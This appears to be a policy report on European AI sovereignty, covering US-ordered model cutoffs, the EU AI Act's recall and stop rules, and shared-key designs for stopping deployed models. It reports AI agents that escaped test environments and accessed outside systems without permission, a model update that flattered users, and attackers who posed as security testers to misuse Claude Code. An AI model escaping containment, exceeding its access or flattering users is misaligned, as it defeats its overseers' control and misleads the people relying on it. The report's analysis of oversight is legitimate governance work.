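Microsoft has become an important customer of Mistral as well as a distributor. In July 2026 it agreed to rent computing power from Mistral in Europe, under a contract the companies called "multibillion dollar" (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral*, 2026). The contract gives Mistral money to build European data centres, but it also means Mistral could lose a lot of income if it angered the US government. The government might threaten to sanction Mistral for serving a particular customer, much as it threatened organisations that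 worked with the International Criminal Court.

Even if Mistral gave in to such a threat, it could not switch off a disconnected copy. So a developer's lack of remote control also protects its customers when a foreign government pressures the developer.

For the same reason, a developer's nationality matters less when a customer can hold the weights. Mistral announced in August that its platform would also run GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral operates the machines, so Z.ai cannot see the requests or withdraw the model, and the Chinese government could not stop the model by ordering Z.ai to do so. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour that Mistral's tests miss. Customers who come to depend on GLM would also need Z.ai to keep publishing new versions.

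### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, was once Germany's best-known hope for an independent model. It is now joining Canada's Cohere, which also sells private deployments to governments and banks. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) announced the plan on 24 April 2026, and €500 million in financing from the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. It is unclear whether the companies have completed the merger.

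Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, so The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reasonably calls the deal an acquisition. A German ministry that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German may therefore end up with a supplier under Canadian control. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build large language models before the deal, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

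More foreign money followed in October, when Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars. The investors include Schwarz, the Canadian government, Nvidia and the Saudi state oil company's investment fund, Prosperity7 Ventures, according to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*.

Canadian control would not necessarily let Ottawa shut down a deployed model. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that the merged business plans to offer its sovereign product on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud. A German company would then operate the machines and could keep a model running without Cohere if it had readable weights and the right to use them. The German data centre would offer much less protection if the model needed a key from Toronto each time it started.

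Schwarz, the operator, owns Lidl, which has stores in the United States, so the US government could put pressure on it even without direct power over the developer. That pressure would not affect a copy on a ministry's own server. A buyer comparing Cohere with Mistral would learn more from the licence and key arrangements than from the companies' nationalities.

### Did the June cutoff bring customers?

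There is little evidence so far that the June cutoff brought European developers many new customers, though it gave Mistral excellent publicity. France responded most clearly. According to 商傳媒's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 17 June, the French government planned to speed up its AI strategy and give civil servants a tool based on Mistral's models. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France needed its own tools. This is good evidence of political demand, but the civil service tool was still only planned at the time of the report.

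Other examples from the same weeks are weaker. The report adds that France's ChapsVision had replaced the American company Palantir as a supplier to France's domestic intelligence agency. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. An intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system within a week, so these decisions probably had earlier causes. The French armed forces agreement and the plan to merge Cohere and Aleph Alpha also came before the cutoff.

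Austria instead urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European servers alone would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the American order covered foreign nationals wherever they were. But the proposal shows that at least one government wanted more reliable access to the American models, which are more capable than Mistral's.

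Investors raised Mistral's valuation from about $13.6 billion, the latest figure Business Insider reported in June, to more than €21 billion in September. The rise is hard to attribute to the cutoff, because news of talks about a much higher valuation appeared within five days of the June order, and the talks may have begun before it. When Mistral announced the funding, it said that it supported more than 125 global enterprises, including Airbus and HSBC, and that demand for control was growing. It did not mention the order or say how many of those customers had arrived since.

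Mistral is also trying to create this demand. In a policy paper, it urges Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI", and Mensch writes in the foreword that controlling AI and infrastructure is "not optional". If governments follow that advice, Mistral may gain public contracts for reasons largely unrelated to Fable 5. Large public tenders often take a year or more, so any contracts the cutoff did prompt might not appear until well into 2027.

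## Who can recall an unsafe model if its developer cannot reach it?

The organisation that runs a copy of a model can almost always stop it. Once the developer has no key, licence or connection to withdraw, it can only warn that organisation, and a regulator can only order the organisation to act. The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, provides for both warnings and orders. But it seldom requires anyone to keep a way to stop a model remotely, and the duties that matter most to a ministry won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

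### Who has to act

The Act assigns duties by role, using the definitions in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A system is the finished product, and the model is one part of it.

An American company might therefore provide a model, while a German contractor provides the system that uses it to assess benefit claims. The contractor would then have the duty to recall the system. If a ministry licenses the weights and builds the system itself, it can be both provider and deployer, and would have to recall the system itself. The American developer would keep only the duties that apply to the model, and being outside the EU would not exempt it from them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus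 on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies abroad that provide or use a system whose output is used in the EU.

### A stop button in the building

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess benefit claims or help decide asylum applications. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. In an asylum office, that might mean returning unfinished cases to human officials.

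The provider can build the stop button into the system or specify one for the deployer to set up. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The customer's staff therefore control the button, and an air-gapped copy can comply fully. Article 14 does not require the developer to have a button too.

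The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, a ministry could run an older system unchanged without any of these controls.

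### When the provider finds the fault

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

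Article 3 defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling. A provider that can't reach a copy could probably comply by telling the ministry to switch it off and then checking that it did, because the definition doesn't require a technical stop. The wording gives little support to the argument that a provider who gave up every means of disabling a system had made a recall impossible, though a strict regulator might make it.

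Article 26 places a matching duty on the deployer, which must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority. A credible warning from the developer would give the deployer such a reason, so the two duties together can lead to a recall even if the developer has no remote switch.

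The duty to suspend works less well against deliberate misuse. A hidden sentence in an uploaded file would trigger it, because such a file can turn up in ordinary work. But an employee who uses the system to write attack code isn't following the instructions for use, so the duty might not apply even if someone noticed.

The drafters anticipated that a provider might disappear. If a deployer identifies a serious incident and can't reach the provider, the deployer takes over the duty to report the incident to the authorities. This would help if the provider had gone bankrupt or if a sanctions order forbade an American provider to answer.

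A national authority can order a deployer to act if it ignores a warning. Under Article 79 of the Act, if the authority finds that a dangerous system breaks the rules, it can give an operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act counts deployers as operators, so the authority could send the order directly to the ministry. However, few rules apply to such a system until the high-risk duties begin.

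### What Brussels can order

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

Article 93 applies only to providers, so it lets the Commission tell an American developer to recall its model but gives it no power over a ministry that already has a copy. The Act also defines "recall" only for systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model involves. The developer would close the endpoint if it hosted the model. If readable weights were on someone else's server, it could stop selling the model and ask customers to delete it. Some contracts, such as Mistral's, let the developer demand deletion when the contract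 ends.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date this regulation took effect. The Commission needs a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, so it might not be able to order measures over a dangerous flaw in a model that complies. The regulation's one example of an interim measure is keeping a model off the market, which would not affect copies already installed.

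The same regulation may make the Commission less dependent on what developers choose to tell it. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights and to the machines that host the model, and can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests. If it found a flaw this way, it could alert national governments even if the developer had said nothing.

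Recent amendments also put the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, in charge of systems whose provider developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, finance and the courts. For these systems, the office can order a recall and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income. The office has no authority over customers outside the provider's corporate group, who remain under national supervision. Before ordering a recall, it must notify the national authority concerned. When a national authority asks it to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is far too long for a ministry with a dangerous model.

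#### The code of practice

Independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to update their risk reports when new evidence undermines them, and to withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable and other measures aren't enough.

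The code is voluntary, and the European Union's July regulation says such codes have "limited legal effect". Signing it gives the developer no new way to reach or monitor a customer's copy.

#### What the rules mean for an unreachable copy

| Rule | Who must act | Effect on a copy the developer cannot reach | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: stop procedure for high-risk systems | Provider designs it; deployer's staff use it | Staff can stop the system on site | December 2027 or August 2028 |
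| Article 20: recall of a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Deployer receives a warning; a technical stop works only if the provider kept one | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26: suspension | Deployer | Deployer must stop using the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 93: recall of a model | Provider of the model | New sales can end; existing customers can receive a warning | August 2026 |

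A chatbot that summarises ordinary documents may not be high-risk. In that case only the last row would apply, and the Act might not require the ministry to follow the warning.

EU lawmakers have already accepted in one narrow area that a provider's duties depend on its control. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban's preamble suggests that providers "retaining effective control", such as through a web interface, could track and report misuse. It also says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. If lawmakers took the same approach to other dangers, a developer whose model runs behind an air gap would have to do very little.

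### Military and intelligence copies

The AI Act's duties on systems do not apply to a copy that only the armed forces use. Article 2(3), in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The French armed forces could therefore keep using a system after its developer had declared the model unsafe. No authority could use the Act to make them stop, and the decision would rest with their own commanders.

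An interior ministry is a harder case, because it may run police, border and intelligence services. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is difficult to distinguish in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. A system used by both an intelligence service and an immigration office would not be "exclusively" for national security, so the Act should apply to it. If the two ran separate copies, the Act could apply to one and not the other.

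### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the Commission's first big test. During testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Anthropic disclosed its case on 31 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its own (Fortune, 2026).

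The Commission then sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

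Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

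Both incidents happened in the developers' own tests and involved copies they could reach, but their control over the models did not prevent the attacks. Being able to stop a model helps only once its developer notices what it is doing.

The inquiries do bear on customers' copies in another way. Virkkunen said the requests deal with "monitoring how models are used" as well as security. Her proposed cloud law would make it harder for foreign developers to do such monitoring in the more sensitive public services. The Commission may ask an American company how it monitors for misuse while European ministries pay extra to prevent that monitoring.

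The Commission could do some of this work itself, but it has few people. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 staff. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the office to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. It would help judge a developer's warning, but its members are mostly academics with other jobs, and few could be on call at the weekend.

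### Why a developer should keep a stop

A developer often knows about a flaw before its customers do, because researchers report problems to it, it runs more tests than any ministry could, and it sees what goes wrong on its own hosted service. It can also repair every hosted copy at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier. A ministry with a disconnected copy would have to install the repair itself, and would stay exposed until it did.

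Hosting a model also lets its developer undo mistakes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and users got the older version back without doing anything.

The developer can also see misuse that no single customer would recognise. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. The hackers had divided their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model they were doing legitimate security tests. If they had used a copy of the model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close and would probably not have detected the attacks.

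The argument for developer control is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders. If a model gives caseworkers wrong answers, the ministry suffers from the mistakes and has a good reason to stop it. But if an employee uses the ministry's copy to attack a hospital abroad, the hospital suffers, and the ministry may not find out. Even if it does, it might hesitate to suspend a useful system to protect strangers. Leaving the decision entirely to the customer seems risky for a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

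### Why a foreign developer should not

A foreign company that can stop its deployed models can halt public services that rely on them in many countries on the same day, and its government can force it to. The June 2026 order cut off every customer's access to two models, and customers had no say. Afterwards, Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). At a European Parliament hearing reported by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to ensure that its model "won't be weaponized for geopolitical gain".

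The dispute over that order also makes it hard to separate safety stops from political ones. A contract allowing the developer to stop a model "for safety reasons only" would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the safety reason was good enough.

Developers can make mistakes even without government pressure. An OpenAI update that made its model flatter users reached a vast number of people before the company understood the problem. A hospital that ran its own copy and tested each new version might never have installed it. The hospital also knows how stopping its model during the working day would affect patients waiting for discharge letters, which a developer that sees a dangerous flaw in the model may not.

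A remote stop also creates a security risk, because anyone who breaks into the developer's key service could shut down the models of every customer who depends on it. Disconnected copies are safer from this kind of attack.

The developer's knowledge seems more valuable than its power to shut a model down, because the developer can warn even a ministry whose copy it cannot reach. Remote shutdown adds safety mainly when the operator is slow, refuses to act or is itself doing the harm. For a tool that summarises letters, these cases are probably too rare to justify giving a foreign company that power. Somebody besides the operator should be able to stop a copy of the most capable hacking models, but that power need not belong to the developer alone.

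### Where the two laws conflict

The AI Act and the European Commission's cloud proposal address different concerns. In the memorandum to the cloud proposal, the Commission writes that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The cloud proposal has no exception for a foreign developer that stops a model for safety reasons.

Suppose an American company provides a high-risk system to a ministry on a level 2 cloud. Article 20 of the AI Act may require the company to disable the system, while the cloud law would require the cloud provider to block the feature that could disable it remotely. The company can still meet its duty by sending a warning, and the ministry must then suspend the system under Article 26. The laws are compatible as long as a European operator is able to stop the system and does so promptly.

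Sovereign control and the recall of unsafe models conflict if the operator delays. The AI Act lets a national authority order a stop, but the authority would first have to learn of the danger, examine it and decide. Meanwhile, the developer that found the flaw could only repeat its warning. The EU could shorten this delay by making developers send urgent warnings to the national authority and the ministry operating the model at the same time. The authority could then call the ministry within hours and ask why the system was still running.

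### Could Europe keep a safety stop without a political one?

The simplest arrangement is to let the operator decide, as the French cloud operator S3NS already does when it chooses whether to install Google's code. For an unsafe model, this would leave the decision with one operator, which may be too reluctant to interrupt its customers' service.

An independent European body could instead hold the keys that decrypt a foreign model's weights, though the published offers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't include such an arrangement. A public agency might withstand American pressure better than a small company such as ProcoliX, since sanctioning an EU agency would be much more hostile than frightening a supplier.

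Renewable licences are common for software but unusual for AI weights. A licence that several parties have to renew would be harder for Washington to abuse than one the developer renews alone.

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can use it together. A developer could apply this to a sealed model by giving one share each to itself, a European agency and the ministry. The copy would need approval from any two of them every week. This is only a possible design, and no company publicly sells it for AI models. It would work as follows:

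- If Washington sanctioned the ministry, the developer would refuse its approval. The agency and the ministry could keep the model running.
- If the developer found a serious flaw and convinced the agency, both would refuse. The ministry could not renew the licence alone, and the model would stop within a week.
- If the developer could not convince the agency, the ministry could continue with the agency's approval. The developer could still publish its warning.
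- If the agency refused for a bad reason, the developer and the ministry could overrule it.

The ministry could still switch off the model at any time, so the weekly limit matters only if the ministry doesn't want to do so. Changing the approval rule should require the same two approvals. Otherwise, an American order could require the developer to rewrite the rule. The arrangement might also be acceptable under the draft cloud law, because the foreign developer could not stop the copy on its own.

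Under this arrangement, once sanctions had stopped the developer from approving renewals, the agency and the ministry would both have to approve each one. The agency would then have the same power over the ministry that the developer used to have, and a failure of the agency's key server could shut down the model. The agency would need a backup server and staff who can judge technical evidence quickly. A determined ministry might also break the model's protection, as with any sealed model.

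Public rules on when a stop is justified would help with any of these designs, and some exist for regulators. The AI Office must publish its decision and name the parties when it finds that a company has broken the rules on systems the Office supervises, or when it makes a company's promises binding. Article 93 places no similar duty on the Commission when it makes requests about models. Developers' contracts can be even vaguer. Mistral's, for example, lets it suspend a customer over a "risk or harm" to anyone. A ministry could ask for a clause that lists the kinds of flaw that justify a stop, requires the developer to send its evidence within a day and sets a date for review. American law would still override the clause, but a stop that breached the clause would be easier to recognise as political.

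The Fable 5 case suggests how shared control might work, although no ministry had its own copy in June 2026. The order gave no details of the danger, so a European agency would have had good reason to keep approving renewals until it saw Amazon's findings. It could then have repeated the tests on other models, as Anthropic did, and might well have decided that the flaw didn't justify a stop. But if the jailbreak had been as serious as US officials thought, the ministries' copies would have stayed vulnerable until the agency finished checking.

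## Should Europe remove US control or negotiate limits on it?

A shared key would limit one developer's power over one model but leave the American laws behind that power unchanged. European governments are getting conflicting advice about those laws. The European Commission and many European suppliers want European companies to own and run the most sensitive services. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a law professor at the University of Surrey who writes for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, argues that shutting out US companies would deprive Europe of the best models and still leave it dependent. Chavez argues that only the US government can limit its own powers, and that it should.

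### The case for European ownership

American orders override an American company's contracts, so supporters of European ownership conclude that a critical service needs an operator outside the reach of American law. Chavez disagrees but concedes that ownership rules are one of the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation.

European cloud companies want to go further than the Commission. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a March 2026 letter in which 25 of their chief executives asked the Commission to reserve a share of public contracts for European providers and to exclude any provider subject to foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. Their companies would win many of those contracts. The Commission's draft law restricts foreign control only at its two highest levels. According to the accompanying impact assessment, quoted in a second Barczentewicz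 brief, ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, reliance on non-European providers will remain "inevitable".

European ownership helps in some cases. A ministry running a Mistral model on its own servers would have been unaffected on 12 June 2026. But the Canadian case against OVHcloud shows that a European owner is not immune to foreign orders. ICLE says a European provider with an office or employee in the United States may also fall under Section 702, an American surveillance law, because it applies to anyone with access to the communications. Washington can also sanction a European company directly or frighten its banks.

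Barczentewicz concludes that European ownership solves only one narrow problem, in which a foreign parent orders its European subsidiary to stop a service. This problem is broader than he suggests, because most European customers of the big American cloud companies deal with such a subsidiary.

### How far behind are European models?

Barczentewicz mainly objects that ownership rules can't create a model Europe doesn't have. He places OpenAI and Anthropic at the front, with Google close behind, and says that Europe's best models are useful but "not in the same class". He bases this on the American companies' larger and faster investment, and doesn't quantify the gap between, for example, Mistral's best model and Anthropic's.

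ClusterMAX 2.1, a ranking by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, rates companies that rent out large groups of AI chips on criteria such as reliability and networking. Nebius, Scaleway and Gcore were the only EU-based companies in its top three tiers in April 2026. Barczentewicz compares this ranking with the winners of the Commission's €180 million cloud tender. Three of the four winners earned a sovereignty rating meaning that no company outside the EU could block their service, and the fourth, which relies on S3NS, got a lower one. Only one of the four appears in ClusterMAX's top three tiers. This is good evidence that a legally well-protected cloud may be a poor place to train a leading model, but it doesn't show how well a European model summarises a file.

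The behaviour of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is better evidence of a gap between US and European models. ENISA spent months trying to get Claude Mythos 5, which it would be unlikely to do if a European model found software flaws equally well.

How much the gap matters depends on the task. Barczentewicz accepts that open-weight models work well for many purposes, and that a rule keeping such work in Europe might do little harm. A ministry can check this by giving a European and an American model the same hundred documents and having its own staff mark the results. The gap probably matters most in cyber defence, where an attacker may be using a better model than the defender. Defence and intelligence agencies have the same problem, and the draft law would push them hardest towards European suppliers.

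The draft's exception for cases without an adequate alternative would let a ministry keep the best model, but the ministry would lose the protection against a cutoff. For the most demanding work, the Commission can't yet offer public bodies both the strongest models and the strongest protection.

### What a European service still needs from America

Even a European model on a European cloud depends on American companies, though it would not lose everything on the same day.

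| Part of the service | Usual dependence | If American supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Mostly designed by Nvidia and made in Asia | Installed chips keep working, but the operator can't easily replace or add to them |
| Firmware and chip software | The chip company writes and repairs it | It keeps working, but known flaws go unfixed |
| Sealed enclaves | Intel, AMD and Nvidia vouch for the hardware | A sealed copy may be unable to restart if its certificates fail |
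| Cloud software | American in services such as S3NS, open source in some others | It keeps working; the operator has to find or write repairs |
| Model weights | European, or downloaded from an American or Chinese developer | Existing readable copies keep working |
| Money | Foreign investors, and banks that need dollars | The operator may lose funding or be unable to pay suppliers |

Most of these dependencies would weaken a service over months or years, so European ownership can protect well against a sudden stop but not against falling behind.

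Europe can't replace the chips soon. Under the Commission's plans, a domestic factory for the most advanced chips would reach only pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Europe is also short of almost 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to the impact assessment, and that gap could reach about 19 gigawatts by 2036. Connecting a new data centre to the electricity grid can take three to ten years.

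Barczentewicz wants Europe to build those data centres anyway, with American chips if necessary, and rent them to American developers. If the developers came to need European capacity, cutting Europe off would hurt them too. He also hopes Europe could use this bargaining power to have American models' weights stored in Europe, which he calls partial protection.

The June order is a reason to doubt that mutual dependence would deter Washington. The government accepted 18 days of lost business for one of America's most valuable AI companies, and left American customers without the models too, because it thought the danger was serious. Europe's best existing leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That leverage is limited because ASML gets its light sources from San Diego, and Washington has used its export rules to shape Dutch policy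 on what ASML may sell. Mutual dependence would probably work better against a trade threat than against an order officials believed was necessary for security.

### Has anyone managed to leave?

France's Health Data Hub, which gives researchers access to medical records, has used Microsoft's cloud since it opened in 2019. In November 2020 the health minister promised to move it within two years, but it was still there in 2025. Its managers had argued that no certified European cloud offered all the services they needed, and each new research project built on Microsoft's tools made leaving harder.

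The International Criminal Court had a much stronger reason to hurry, but almost a year passed between its decision to replace Microsoft Office and its decision to drop all American-owned systems. Replacing an office suite is also easier than replacing the systems that hold the court's evidence, because the new systems must preserve files in a form that judges will accept.

Delay is the clearest drawback in both cases. An AI model may be easier to replace than a health database, because a new model can read the same documents the old one did. But a ministry that has connected its model to an American company's search tools, logins and case-management software will also have to rebuild those connections. To know how long that takes before an order arrives, it has to try it.

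### Could Washington bind itself?

Chavez starts from the fact that the powers belong to the US government and that no product or European law can remove them. He proposes that Washington promise to use them against allies only under fixed rules:

- It would need a specific reason, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach.
- It would normally give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would say which law it was using.
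- It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover.
- If it restricted a whole model, it would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest form that worked.
- AI systems behind essential public services, such as health care, would keep running even during a full cutoff.

Allies would have to keep security commitments in return. Chavez would test the rules in deals under the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government supports exports of American AI, and later write them into law. For data, he wants investigators to approach a foreign government body directly before going to its cloud provider.

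If these rules had been in force in June 2026, officials would probably have called the jailbreak a serious security breach and used the emergency procedure, so the order might still have come on a Friday evening. But they would have had to explain why a flaw in Fable 5 required cutting off vetted organisations in allied countries that used Mythos 5 for defence. The rules would have done more to narrow the order than to prevent it. They would not have helped the International Criminal Court, because it is not an ally and the administration openly wants to dismantle it.

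#### Promises Washington has made before

The United States used to make the civilian GPS signal deliberately less accurate. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. This is the strongest precedent because it changed the equipment as well as the policy. A later president could withdraw the promise but would need new satellites, or another method such as local jamming, to degrade the signal again. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a model delivered with no key server, expiring licence or open update channel. Washington could permanently give up its power over such a copy, but the developer would also lose the ability to stop it for safety reasons.

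Executive Order 14086 requires US intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets Europeans bring complaints to a special review court. The EU relied on the order when it approved the Data Privacy Framework. The order is still in force, but ICLE notes that a separate board that reviews the safeguards lost its quorum after dismissals in January 2025. An administration can therefore weaken a restraint by removing the people who check it, without changing the text. For this reason, Chavez wants a law that protects the people who judge complaints as well as the rules they apply.

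The United Arab Emirates has an assurance closer to what Europe might want. The Trump administration has promised it continued access to American AI chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. The promise includes no comparable guarantee for models, so Emirati customers lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the Emirates, said trusted partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

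#### Why a president can take a promise back

An executive order is a president's instruction to the government's own departments. It needs no vote in Congress, and that president or a later one can cancel it with another order. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office.

The US government's power to cut off a customer comes from laws that only Congress can repeal. A president could promise by executive order not to use export controls against allies, but the law would still allow the controls, and cancelling the order would restore the power at once. Existing export rules let officials revoke a licence "without notice".

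If a government broke a public promise, other governments would trust its next one less. Chavez thinks that even an informal assurance can restrain an administration for this reason. A law would be much safer, since both houses of Congress would have to agree to repeal it. But any such law would almost certainly contain an emergency exception, and officials could have invoked it in June. Europeans should therefore look closely at who decides that there is an emergency and how soon a court can review that decision.

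### What became of the "trusted partners"?

The US government was already using the phrase "trusted partners" before the cutoff. On 2 June 2026 the White House created a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. ICLE says the government also helps choose the trusted partners who get the models early.

Two weeks later, at the G7 summit in Évian, allied governments tried to get on such a list. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates discussed exempting a limited number of partners from the ban, mainly in conversations with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports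 that the leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that Europeans and Americans had a mutual interest in being able to "safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

Allies did not get their exemption. The "certain trusted partners" that Lutnick readmitted to Mythos 5 in June were all American, and he later lifted the controls for everyone, which made an exemption unnecessary.

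ENISA eventually gained access to Mythos 5 and began testing it in September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the talks took five months and that the agency is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier and that the agency still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1. The agency can now study the model's dangers, but it is no better protected against another order than it was in June.

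#### A pact about supply chains

Europe and the United States made more progress on a different agreement, Pax Silica. This American-led initiative began in December 2025 and aims to secure the supply of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. The EU joined on or shortly before 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents such international cooperation as contributing to Europe's technological sovereignty.

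Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* reports that the declaration is not legally binding and that the Commission would ask Washington to confirm that Europe can buy advanced chips without export restrictions. French critics called the pact colonisation. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* gives two readings of the decision: Europe makes too few of the chips that matter and may do better shaping the rules from inside, or it has tied itself to an export-control system that Washington runs.

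The Commission's two policies also conflict. Under its draft cloud law, a home country's power to withhold advanced technology would count against a company, but Pax Silica depends on partners who use that power against China. ICLE calls this an internal inconsistency. The Commission could answer that it objects only to controls aimed at Europe, but the draft contains no such limit.

In November the United States tried to widen the pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists ten signatories of the resulting declaration, including Britain, Japan and the Emirates. None is in the EU. An American official expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden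 to sign the following week, according to iNews24's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report.

The declaration's signatories agree to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer to adversaries. Chavez would ask allies for this kind of security commitment and have Washington promise notice, review and continuity of service in exchange. So far, Europe has not obtained those promises.

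### What each approach would leave to the developer

European ownership would transfer the power to stop a model to European companies. At the strictest levels, an American developer would have few copies to stop, because ministries would mostly use other companies' models. If a French company hosted the replacement, it could still suspend a ministry's access or install a new safeguard as quickly as Anthropic can, and the French government could order it to do so. A German ministry may find this risk acceptable, since France and Germany are both bound by EU law and can take disputes to the same court.

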